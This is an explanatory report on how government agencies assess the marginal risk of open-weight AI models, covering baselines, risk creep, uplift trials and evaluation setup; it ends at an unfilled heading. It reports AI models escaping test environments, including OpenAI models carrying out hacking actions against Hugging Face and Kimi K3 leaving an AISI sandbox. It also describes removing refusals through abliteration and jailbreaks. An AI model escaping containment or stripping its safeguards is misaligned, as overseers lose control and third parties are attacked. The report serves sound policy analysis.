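# How government agencies assess the risks of open-weight AI models

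## Open-weight models and the public bodies that assess them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, are available for anyone to download, run and change. A closed model stays on computers controlled by its developer or the developer's partners, and everyone else uses it through a website, an app or a programming interface (API). The Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai have released leading open-weight models. OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind also have open-weight models, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Governments are interested in these releases because the models have become good at tasks with criminal and military uses, especially cyberattacks, and because nobody can recall a model once it is published.

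### Weights, licences and what a user can do

A model's weights are the numbers it uses to calculate an output from an input, such as a typed question. The developer sets them through training, running the model on an enormous number of examples and repeatedly adjusting the weights to bring the outputs closer to the ones it wants. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which published the federal government's report on open model weights in 2024, lists other factors that affect performance, including the training data and the model's architecture, or the plan of the calculation. Someone who downloads a model needs its weights and architecture but not its training data, and doesn't have to pay to train it again.

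A user who has the model's files can alter it in several ways. Fine-tuning is further training on new data, such as text in a language the developer neglected. Quantisation stores the weights as less precise numbers, so the model takes up less memory. Pruning removes some of the weights, and merging combines several models into one. All of these take much less skill, money and computing power than training a model from scratch, and NTIA expected the difference to grow.

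Running the largest models is harder. IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 has about 744 billion parameters (for most purposes another word for weights), of which about 40 billion are active at a time. In *GLM-5.3*, Cornelißen (2026) puts the minimum for running it at 217 gigabytes and calls the hardware hurdle brutal. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Dell's model catalogue, in its entry for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, lists only one compatible machine, a server with Nvidia's B300 data-centre processors. Few people own such a server, but anyone with the money can rent one from a cloud company. The software is easier to set up. The download page for *GLM-5.3* gives two short commands, one to install a serving program and one to start the model on it.

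"Open-weight" is a looser term than "open source". Under the European Union's AI Act, a free and open-source model must have a licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute it, and its developer must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use, according to the wording quoted in Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you*. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that the licence must allow all this without monetisation. An open-weight release guarantees only that people can download the weights. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) notes that such a release need not include the training data or unrestricted rights to modify and redistribute the model.

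Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot published in November 2026, illustrates the difference. According to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, its licence permits use, modification and redistribution, but a company that sells access to the model and takes in more than $20 million a year must first sign an agreement with Moonshot. That condition would probably make it hard for the licence to meet the Commission's definition of open source. This matters legally in Europe, where developers of open-source models are exempt from some paperwork unless the model is among the most advanced.

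### Why publication is irreversible

Developers protect closed models with model-level and system-level safeguards. Model-level safeguards are trained into the weights, mainly by teaching the model to decline harmful requests. System-level safeguards operate outside the model and include filters that screen requests and answers, usage monitoring, and account bans. Developers can turn these on and off without changing the weights. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by the British and American government institutes for AI testing, compared Kimi K3 with American closed models. The testers used versions of the closed models with system-level safeguards turned off to measure their full capability, but the public versions have these safeguards on.

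Every system-level safeguard depends on the developer controlling access to the model. On a closed service, a request for help growing a dangerous pathogen goes to the developer's servers, where a filter can block it and a log can record it. If staff later notice a suspicious pattern in the log, they can close the account, tighten the filter or retrain the model. Because users have no copies of the model, the correction reaches all of them. As a last resort, the company can switch the model off. CBS News reports that in 2026 Anthropic banned and reported accounts after finding people using its Claude models in ways that might have supported work on biological weapons, then used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards.

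If the same person has the weights on a private machine, the request never reaches the developer, so there is no log to read. The user can leave out the filter, which is a separate program, and there is no account to close. The developer can publish a corrected version, but the old files still work and the user can keep using them. The developer can also delete the weights from Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, but people who already have them can pass them on. NTIA gives the example of the French company Mistral AI, which released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party controls it. For models with dangerous capabilities, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the resulting risk of misuse as persistent and irreversible.

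Model-level safeguards come with the weights, but users can edit the weights. One technique, abliteration, makes a model stop refusing requests of any kind, and CBS News counted more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under the search term "abliterated". Good behaviour in ordinary use therefore offers limited reassurance. In its summary of a test of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, NIST (2026), the US standards agency that houses CAISI, rated the model as potentially more robust against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals, than other Chinese open-weight models. It added that users who host an open-weight model themselves can circumvent its safeguards, however robust.

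NTIA points out that users also jailbreak closed models and can sometimes weaken their safeguards by fine-tuning them through an API, though the developer of a closed model can still respond. Some control over open models also remains in practice, because the largest and most heavily used ones tend to run in commercial data centres, and NTIA considers size and use important in judging whether legal steps such as takedown requests can limit a model's spread. Z.ai has tried to use this control through the licence for GLM-5.3, which IlSoftware.it reports requires certain companies above a revenue threshold to undergo a safety review by Z.ai if they host the model for others. This may restrain a large cloud business but will do little to stop a criminal group with a rented server.

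On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks of testing and strengthening because the model had become so capable at finding and exploiting security flaws. It gave access only to selected security partners in controlled environments. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai also acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public.

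### The benefits that agencies recognise

The permanence of a release is also a benefit. Developers of closed models can change or retire them, sometimes harming people who have built on them, whereas downloaded weights stay the same. AISI lists this stability among the benefits of open-weight models, along with private hosting, adaptation to particular tasks and paying only for computing. Private hosting matters most where data are confidential, and NTIA gives health care and finance as examples.

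In AISI's tests, one long run on a simulated network attack cost roughly $85 at the developers' advertised prices with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, two closed models from Anthropic, against an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each run processed the same amount of text, but the models did not all get equally far. On tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28.

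Research is the other large benefit. Some safety work, including part of what AISI's Model Transparency team does, requires direct access to the weights. In a separate post on managing the risks of open-weight models, AISI says they increase transparency, let many outsiders probe a model for faults, and make the market less concentrated. Open-weight models can also help defenders against cyberattacks. Axios reports that when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, the safeguards on leading American closed models blocked Hugging Face's attempts to analyse the breach, so it used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 instead.

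Regulators accept much of this. The European Commission justifies its exemptions for open-source models on the grounds that they support research and innovation. China's Ministry of Commerce has proposed licensing the export of some powerful models, but its spokesperson promises automatic licences in cases involving open-source development (Global Times, *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*).

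### Evidence, tests and legal powers

An official body can test a model without having the power to decide whether it is released. AISI and CAISI published their joint findings on Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, four days before the date by which Moonshot had promised the weights. They reported that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting offensive cyber operations, and that it had completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. Neither institute had the power to delay the release, and Moonshot went on to publish the weights. Testing models, gathering evidence for general policy and imposing legal conditions on releases are separate official tasks that mostly fall to different bodies.

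A 2023 executive order required NTIA to analyse the benefits, risks and implications of powerful AI models with widely available weights. NTIA assessed their marginal risk, meaning the risk that wide availability of the weights adds to what closed models and other technology already pose. Its report served as a basis for policy recommendations and placed no duty on developers.

CAISI and AISI test particular models. CAISI, renamed CAISSI in 2026, makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, and assesses foreign adversaries' systems for capability, security flaws and hidden malicious behaviour. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists these duties but no power to compel access to a model or stop its release.

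AISI's stated purpose, in *Our Research Agenda*, is to equip governments with "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". It has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and says it gets access to leading models before deployment. The companies grant this access voluntarily. The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, argued in July 2026 that Britain needs a regulator that can compel access and set conditions for release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The following month, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended the voluntary system but did not rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

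The European Commission's AI Office has legal powers over providers of the most advanced AI models, including open-source ones, who must assess and reduce serious risks. Providers do not need a licence from the office before they publish a model, but since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information and access to a model, require measures against risk, impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, and ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model (European Commission, *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*). It can also test models as a step towards enforcement. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that the office may do so when the documents it has requested prove insufficient, or when its scientific panel warns of a systemic risk. Recall is the weakest of these powers against open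 weights, because an order to the provider does not affect copies on other people's machines.

China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) controls exports and, with the Ministry of Science and Technology, keeps a catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence, as Xinhua's *China revises catalog of technologies subject to export controls* describes. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), on 16 October 2026 the two ministries proposed adding the weights of certain very large or highly ranked models to the technologies that require a licence, and ordered exporters to register transfers of the listed technologies until the new catalogue takes effect.

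There is no agreed rule on what legal consequences follow from a test result. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a survey of practice in Europe, the United States, China and Britain, found no commonly adopted standard for when or how a developer should release an advanced model openly.

### The models that recur

Much recent official testing concerns a few Chinese models, partly because they have led the open-weight field. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released, and AISI chose GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro as possible leaders in cyber capability. ANI's *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro* reported that Moonshot had launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own service first and promised to release the weights by 4 November.

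| Model | Developer | Release date |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | DeepSeek | August 2025 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | 6 November 2025 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | April 2026 |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 16 June 2026 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 16 July 2026; weights due by 27 July |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | Announced 14 August 2026; weights 28 August |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 23 October 2026; weights 4 November |

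The developers of Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro published the weights, or planned to, about 11 to 14 days after first announcing each model. During that time, the developer still controls access and can change what it publishes in response to a tester's findings. NTIA describes staged release as a way to allow time for safety research, and quotes an estimate that substantial research into a model's social and technical effects takes several weeks, often months and sometimes years.

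## Choosing a baseline: how much risk does a release add?

An assessor reviewing a model before its weights go public has to decide what to compare it with, and that choice can determine the result before anyone runs a test. A model that explains how to culture a dangerous bacterium may seem alarming compared with a world without AI, but unremarkable compared with a search engine that finds the same instructions. Absolute risk is the total risk, whatever its source. Marginal risk is the difference between the risk with the release and the risk in some other situation, called the baseline.

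### The comparators

NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) counted a risk as marginal only if it met all of these conditions:

- **Compared with closed models:** the risk is greater because the weights are public.
- **Compared with other technology:** the risk is greater than the risk from search engines and other non-AI products, and from AI models too small to count as "dual-use foundation models". That legal term covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could seriously threaten security or public health.
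- **Compared with earlier open-weight models:** future releases would add to the risk from weights that are already public.

NTIA included earlier open-weight models in its baseline because a government can't withdraw weights that people already have, so a restriction works best on unreleased models. Comparing a new model with earlier ones matters less for other policies, such as controls on laboratory materials.

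How much risk a release adds depends on the baseline, as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from August 2025, shows. Before releasing it, OpenAI tested it on the practical know-how and troubleshooting that biological work requires. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model and about the same as two other open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2. The best models on the test came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. The release therefore added little to what the other open-weight models already offered. It added no new ability beyond the closed model's, but it put nearly the same ability where OpenAI could not filter or log requests. If the baseline is a novice working without AI, the release may have added a great deal.

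*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists other possible baselines: human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date, the developer's own previous model and a competitor's model. An assessor can also use a hypothetical baseline, such as the same model released only through an API. The assessor then has to check how well the API's safeguards work, because users get round those too.

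NTIA argued for using marginal risk to avoid restricting open models more tightly than alternatives with a similar balance of risks and benefits. It added that the existence of equally unsafe systems did not alone make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model.

### The steps of an analysis

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of how to make this comparison, using a method adapted from threat modelling in computer security. The assessor first defines a specific threat, including who would misuse the model, with what resources and by what method. "Cyberattack" is too broad, because finding flaws in software and writing malware need separate analyses. The assessor then works out how much of this harm already happens without open models and what already limits it, such as spam filters and criminal law.

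The assessor can estimate how much risk open models add only after these steps. If a model repeats what is on Wikipedia, or writes scam emails that existing filters catch, it may add very little risk. The assessor next considers how easily defenders could respond to any new risk, perhaps using the same models. Finally, the assessor writes down the assumptions behind the estimate, such as how fast models will improve or get cheaper to run. Kapoor and colleagues worked through two cases.

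| Step | Automated search for software flaws | Altered sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Hackers, small groups or states look for flaws to exploit | Individuals or online groups target acquaintances and public figures |
| Existing risk | Attackers already use automated tools, and need only one flaw | People already use Photoshop and face-swapping programs; one Telegram bot produced over 100,000 images |
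| Existing defences | Layered security, defenders' own searches, rewards for reporting flaws | Platforms can remove known images, but the software is already widespread |
| Added risk | Low: no known case of successful malicious use of an open model | Considerable: non-experts can make images of a chosen person, and victims have suffered documented harm |
| Ease of new defences | Good: defenders can use the same models and have better access to their own systems | Poor: some models run on a phone, though authorities can act against specially tailored models and the images themselves |
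| Uncertainty | Assumes defenders keep better tools, invest in using them and do not lose ground as models improve | Assumes people will keep misusing models that are already public |

The low estimate for software flaws dates from February 2024 and depends on the assumptions in the last row. Models have since become much better at this work, and some, such as Kimi K3, can occasionally complete a whole simulated attack. An assessor today would have to redo the analysis.

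For sexual images, Kapoor and colleagues compared open image generators with Photoshop and closed generators, and found that the open ones added considerable risk. NTIA noted that people make such images with models well below 10 billion parameters. Under NTIA's conditions, a harm that small models cause equally well is not a marginal risk of large ones. Both conclusions can be true because NTIA had to report on a legally defined class of large models. It still included the images among the harms to weigh.

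Kapoor and colleagues also used the steps to check seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from disinformation to biological weapons, and found the analysis incomplete in six. They concluded that none of the six was enough to show an increase in risk from open models, but did not conclude that the studies were wrong. The gaps help explain why people disagreed so sharply, since researchers were working on different steps of the same analysis. One researcher could show that an open model gave accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic, while another could reply that the same information was online.

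The framework isn't enough to decide whether to release a model. It doesn't include a way to weigh added risk against added benefit, and it leaves out the downsides of withholding a model. It also covers only threats that somebody has thought of.

### The NTIA inquiry of 2024

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required both NTIA's report to the president and a public consultation. The request for comment, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights* (Federal Register, 2024), was open from 26 February to 27 March 2024. In it, NTIA asked how the risks of public weights compared with those of closed models and of other software, and whether anyone could estimate how long open models took to match closed ones.

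NTIA received 332 comments and held two public events. Commenters generally supported a marginal-risk approach. Supporters included Meta and Microsoft, which had both released open models, but also the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and several civil society groups. Databricks, a data and AI company, went further and argued that the benefits of open weights substantially outweighed the marginal risks even for the most capable models.

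NTIA saw two ways open weights might increase the danger from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The weights could reach people who could neither build an advanced model nor jailbreak a closed one, and users could pass on modified copies and instructions without the developer knowing. But NTIA judged that no model of the time, open or closed, gave more help with making such weapons than information already on the internet. Lack of information might not be the main obstacle, since a weapon-maker also needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill. NTIA was more concerned about future models that reasoned better over many steps or had trained on sensitive data. It also singled out biological design tools, which help scientists design proteins or DNA, because they could produce new information as well as repeat what is known. Some of these tools had only hundreds of millions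 of parameters, far too few to meet the order's definition.

NTIA found the added cyber risk unclear and likely to vary with the type of attack and the attacker's skill. Open models might help people write malware, find security flaws or produce convincing phishing messages. NTIA thought phishing and other ways of tricking people might be the most significant near-term use. But low-skilled attackers had already been getting better tools for years, such as Metasploit, a free program for testing and exploiting security flaws. Experienced hackers might not bother to change methods that worked.

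NTIA concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights, but also did not show that restrictions would never be appropriate. Its *FACT SHEET* (2024), issued on 30 July, summarized the advice as monitoring for risks while leaving current models unrestricted. Fortune (2024) reported that Alan Davidson, who led NTIA, contrasted the report with the previous year's focus on AI becoming too powerful and called it "a more balanced view".

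NTIA argued for waiting because a ban would stop researchers from gathering the evidence that the government lacked. It added that a ban could push investment and talent abroad, and that the risks would remain if other countries kept publishing weights. But NTIA acknowledged that if the government waited, evidence of a serious danger might arrive only after a dangerous model was public.

Its answer was a continuing programme in three stages:

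1. **Collect evidence.** The government would test models, support outside research, and encourage or where appropriate require audits, including of closed models. Closed models matter here because their abilities tend to appear later in open ones. For each risk, officials would choose indicators to watch and set thresholds.
2. **Evaluate it.** Officials would compare the indicators with the thresholds. They would also track the "policymaking runway", NTIA's name for the lag between closed and open models, which is the time available to prepare.
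3. **Act on it.** If the added risk substantially outweighed the added benefit, the government could restrict access to models or act elsewhere, for example by controlling materials or improving email filters.

An appendix showed how this might work for weapons, using a grid with two indicators. One was the level of education a person would need to make a weapon with a model's help, from a specialised doctorate down to an average adult's. The other was how hard the materials were to get, from a heavily regulated supplier to a local shop. If the task took a doctorate and heavily regulated materials, the example response was to do nothing. If someone with a master's degree could do it with materials that a specialist supplier sold without legal restrictions, officials would consider restricting either the models or the materials. If an average adult could do it but the materials were already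 heavily regulated, officials could still restrict the models. NTIA offered the grid as an illustration and left real thresholds to subject experts.

The programme was not binding. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, according to the US Code notes reproduced by CustomsMobile. His administration has partly sought to promote open models. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, linked open-weight AI to sovereignty, privacy and customisation in a 2025 speech to Asia-Pacific ministers. As of August 2026, a separate framework for testing advanced models before release did not include open models, though officials might add them, according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026).

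Parts of NTIA's programme survive as separate pieces of work. CAISI tests individual open-weight models, and both CAISI and AISI have compared open-weight models with closed ones. But there is still no agreed threshold at which a test result would lead to a particular response.

### How small additions accumulate

An agency that compares each model only with the models already available can miss a large increase in risk that builds up over many releases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every release raises the risk of some harm by 10% over the release before, and that the agency investigates only rises of more than 20%. It would never investigate, even though the risk would nearly double after seven releases (1.1^7 ≈ 1.95). If it instead compared every model with the risk level before the first release, it would start investigating at the second release, when the risk would be 21% above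 that level.

The steps also get bigger. The first release adds 10 units and the seventh adds almost 18, though both are 10% increases. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating added risk in absolute terms for a related reason: a 5% rise in heart attacks would cause far more extra deaths than a 5% rise in shark attacks.

*Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls this accumulation "risk creep" and notes that one irresponsible developer can move the baseline for everyone. Open weights make the problem worse because a published model remains part of the baseline, whereas retiring a closed model or strengthening its safeguards lowers the baseline again. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) therefore rejects judging an open-weight release against the previous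 one, which it calls a "slippery slope".

An open release can also affect closed models. Microsoft's 2025 safety policy took into account the open-weight models already available when judging how much risk a new model added. OpenAI's policy that year allowed it to relax safeguards if another developer had released an equally dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI had to confirm that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Williams and colleagues warn of a race to the bottom, in which the least careful company sets the standard for the rest. They point out that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to allow fewer safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

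They also question whether a second dangerous model adds no risk. The risk of deliberate misuse would stay the same only if criminals knew about the first model, could easily switch to it and gained nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues doubt that the first two conditions always hold, and think the third is unlikely because models have different strengths. They wrote about companies weakening their safeguards, but the argument also applies to open weights, since a new model that is no more capable than an old one may be better known or run on cheaper hardware. Accidents are a simpler case. The harm from bad medical advice, for example, grows with the number of people who receive it.

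A developer's marginal risk can be small even when disaster is nearly certain. A discussion on the LessWrong forum, *marginal risk is bs*, starts from three developers, each with an independent 80% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. With only two developers, it is still 96%. Each developer could truthfully claim to add only about three percentage points of risk, while running a project that no regulator would accept on its own.

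Judging every model by total risk would blame it for harm that would happen without it. Criminals used ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, long before they had language models. If a regulator limited the total risk from ransomware and the world was already over that limit, every new model would fail, even one that was useless to criminals, and blocking these models would not reduce attacks. For this reason, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* favours marginal risk where AI worsens an existing danger, but not where AI creates a new one, such as a system escaping human control, because there is no earlier risk to subtract. Total risk is also harder to measure than marginal risk, because catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances.

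Assessors can avoid much of the difficulty by comparing every model with the technology of a fixed date, such as 2023. All the risk that AI has added since then counts against the model, but risks that existed earlier do not. Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for its initial assessments of a model before safeguards, according to the Frontier Model Forum's 2025 report. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers' policies were inconsistent about which kind of baseline they used. It recommends that developers state their baseline explicitly and prepare to reduce the combined risk before it becomes unacceptable.

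Fixing the baseline at 2023 has drawbacks too. The Frontier Model Forum objects that a fixed standard could hold back careful developers while others go ahead, and that threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI. The comparison also gets harder every year, as the world in which people would use the model grows less like that of 2023. And a fixed date doesn't show what to do about a particular release. In the invented example, blocking the seventh model would still leave the risk at about 177.

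An agency therefore needs both figures. The total risk added since a fixed date shows whether the overall level is acceptable, and the risk added by the latest model shows how much blocking it would help. If the total is too high but the latest addition is small, controls on materials or stronger defences may reduce risk more than restricting one model. NTIA's example grid was already close to this approach. It used the level of education a person would need to make a weapon with a model's help, which would keep falling as models improved, however small each improvement was.

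### What would show added risk

The most direct evidence comes from uplift trials, which compare the results of people who attempt a task with a model's help with those of people who have only the baseline tools. For dangerous tasks, researchers have mostly used internet searches as the baseline. Kapoor and colleagues cite two such studies from early 2024, which found that language models did not significantly increase access to the information needed for a biological attack. Those results apply to the models of the time and to finding information, which is only part of making a weapon.

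A trial that uses the internet as its baseline also can't show what one more open-weight model adds. That would require giving some participants the new model and others the best models already available, as *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* suggests. If the two groups do equally well, the trial needs many participants to rule out a small difference, which matters because small differences accumulate over successive releases. It would be hard to recruit and test that many people in the 11 to 14 days between the announcement and publication of recent Chinese models.

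Incident data have different problems. Developers of open-weight models have no logs to search for misuse, and victims may have records of an attack without knowing which model the attacker used. In 2026, Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions by two OpenAI models that had escaped a test, The Daily Signal reported. OpenAI had announced that the models were its own, but a criminal running downloaded weights would not disclose which model they used. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues found tools advertised on the dark web as able to find software flaws automatically, but could not tell whether the tools used open models.

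Even a confirmed case of misuse does not by itself show that a release added risk. NTIA cited a report that attackers might have used Meta's open-weight Llama 2 to help steal employees' login details. To count this as marginal risk, an assessor would need to know whether the attackers would have failed with a closed model, another open model or an ordinary hacking tool.

When trials and incidents are scarce, researchers can build an estimate from smaller parts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts with a scenario in which nobody uses language models, estimates each factor from historical frequencies, incident reports and expert opinion, and then estimates how AI would change each one. To check that expert review worked, the researchers gave one cybersecurity reviewer twelve probabilities to assess, three of which they had falsified. *Toward Quantitative Modeling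 of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the method to attacks ranging from phishing to ransomware against small businesses. It uses a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities in which changing one alters the others.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, criminals without AI attempt 1,000 ransomware attacks a year, 5% succeed, and each success costs $100,000, for a total of $5 million. With the models already available, they attempt 1,400 and 6% succeed, which costs $8.4 million. After a new open-weight release, they attempt 1,500 with the same success rate, which costs $9 million. AI as a whole has added $4 million, of which the new release accounts for $0.6 million. Both published methods use a baseline without AI, so they estimate the $4 million. To estimate the $0.6 million, an agency would also need the $8.4 million figure, which depends on knowing how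 criminals use existing models.

Agencies have had little of this evidence. NTIA explained in 2024 that this was partly because researchers mostly study models that are already public. Their work can establish a baseline for the next release but can't measure that release in advance. NTIA also warned that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of the risks. In November 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* still found that most evaluations did not systematically compare models with existing tools and closed models.

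The same framework warns against relying on a single comparison at release, because people can later fine-tune the model and weaken its protections further. It gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason through problems in steps. Better reasoning makes misuse more practical if the model remains easy to jailbreak. The framework proposes agreeing in advance on events that would trigger a new comparison. Open weights can't be recalled after release, but a new comparison can still alert defenders and correct the baseline for the next release.

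## Obtaining a model and testing what it can do

Before an agency can compare a new model with a baseline, it has to choose which models to test and measure what they can do. Hugging Face alone hosts thousands of altered copies of existing models, far too many to test. AISI picks the open-weight models that seem likely to be the best at the ability it is studying. After its July 2026 tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, it planned to add Kimi K3 once Moonshot had published the weights. Testing the leading models makes good use of a small staff, because it shows the greatest ability a criminal could get by downloading a model. But it misses small specialised models that would never lead a general ranking, such as the biological design tools that worried NTIA.

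The leading open-weight model also changes quickly. CAISI (2026) completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after the model's release, and published the findings on 17 July. Moonshot had launched Kimi K3 the day before, and it went on to outscore GLM-5.2. NIST published an earlier CAISI test, of Kimi K2 Thinking, about five weeks after that model's release. More recently, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models on a cyber index kept by the research organisation Epoch AI.

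### Setting up the model

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on cloud servers that it controlled. It therefore tested the same files that anyone else could download, without any filter that a host might add. CAISI warns that tests run through Z.ai's API or a copy hosted by another company could give different results, especially on security and safeguards. Self-hosting also keeps the test questions away from the developer, who might otherwise use them to train the next model. CAISI could not self-host OpenAI's and Anthropic's closed models, so it tested them through cloud APIs. Test servers also have to contain a model while it practises hacking. The American security firm Frontier Security reported that Kimi K3 had escaped from an AISI test environment, according to The Straits Times' *China's top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say*.

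A model can score badly because the testers set it up wrongly. To check for this, CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on two tests for which Z.ai had published scores: GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions written by experts, and the 2026 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition. CAISI reproduced Z.ai's results, which makes a serious setup error unlikely. But both tests consist of short questions, so they might not reveal a fault that appears only after the model has taken hundreds of steps using software tools.

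CAISI also followed Z.ai's recommended settings, including the maximum amount of reasoning before each answer. In the mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai that told the model to give an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. Without that prompt, the scores were 5 to 10% lower.

Evaluators also choose the numerical precision at which to run a model. CAISI ran a version of GLM-5.2 that stores its weights as 8-bit numbers (FP8) rather than the 16-bit version (FP16), because Z.ai itself appeared to serve the 8-bit version to customers. Weights stored at 8 bits need half as much memory as at 16. For a model the size of GLM-5.3, which has about 744 billion parameters, that means roughly 744 gigabytes instead of 1,488. The reproduced scores gave CAISI some assurance that the lower precision had not significantly harmed performance.

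People with less hardware can compress a model further. Cornelißen's minimum of 217 gigabytes for GLM-5.3 is only about 2.3 bits per parameter. A copy that small may perform worse than the one an agency tests, so the official score may not apply to it.

### Budgets and safeguards

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For long tasks, CAISI placed each model in a ReAct agent, a simple program that lets the model reason, run a command, read the result and repeat. A model usually solves more tasks when it can continue for longer, so testers have to set a limit.

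CAISI allowed 1 million weighted tokens on two of its tests, CTF-Archive and PortBench, and 500,000 on SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems. An agent rereads much of its history at every step, and rereading costs less than writing new text, so CAISI counted output tokens in full, unique input at 23% and total input at 2%. For example, if a model writes 200,000 tokens and receives 500,000 tokens of unique input, and rereading brings its total input to 10 million, its weighted total is 200,000 + 115,000 + 200,000 = 515,000, about half the larger budget.

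ExploitBench (Lee and Brumley, 2026), a test of turning software flaws into attacks, limits each attempt to 300 turns. Lee and Brumley argue that a spending limit would penalise models with high prices and a time limit would penalise those on slow servers. But the same turn limit can still lead to very different spending. In their tests, an attempt cost $203.93 on average with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and $6.49 with GLM-5.1, the predecessor of GLM-5.2. A criminal with a fixed sum could therefore buy about 31 attempts with GLM-5.1 for each one with Mythos Preview. The extra attempts would help only if GLM-5.1 had some chance of success, and it never got close to a full exploit in these tests.

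AISI limits its shorter cyber tasks to 2.5 million tokens each so that it can compare new models with old ones. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* says that this limit, along with a simple agent program, leads to an underestimate of what models can do. On its simulated networks, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens and expects that performance would keep improving with more, especially for recent models. The scores therefore measure what a model can do within a particular token budget, and an attacker who can pay for more tokens may get further.

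The last step is to make the comparison with closed models fair. CAISI therefore measured the capabilities of the three American models, Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, without their system-level safeguards. Otherwise, a filter that blocked a hacking task would have counted as a failure by the model, and the open-weight models would have seemed closer to the frontier than they were. All the models kept their model-level safeguards, and CAISI did not test copies modified to remove refusals.

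Comparing an open-weight model with closed models that have their filters off is the right way to judge how advanced it is, but not to judge its marginal risk, because the public cannot use the closed models that way. If a filter on GPT-5.5 stops a criminal from developing an exploit, a weaker open-weight model could still add to what that criminal can do. To measure marginal risk, an agency would also need to test the closed models as the public gets them and find out how often people get round their filters.

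### Four tests of capability

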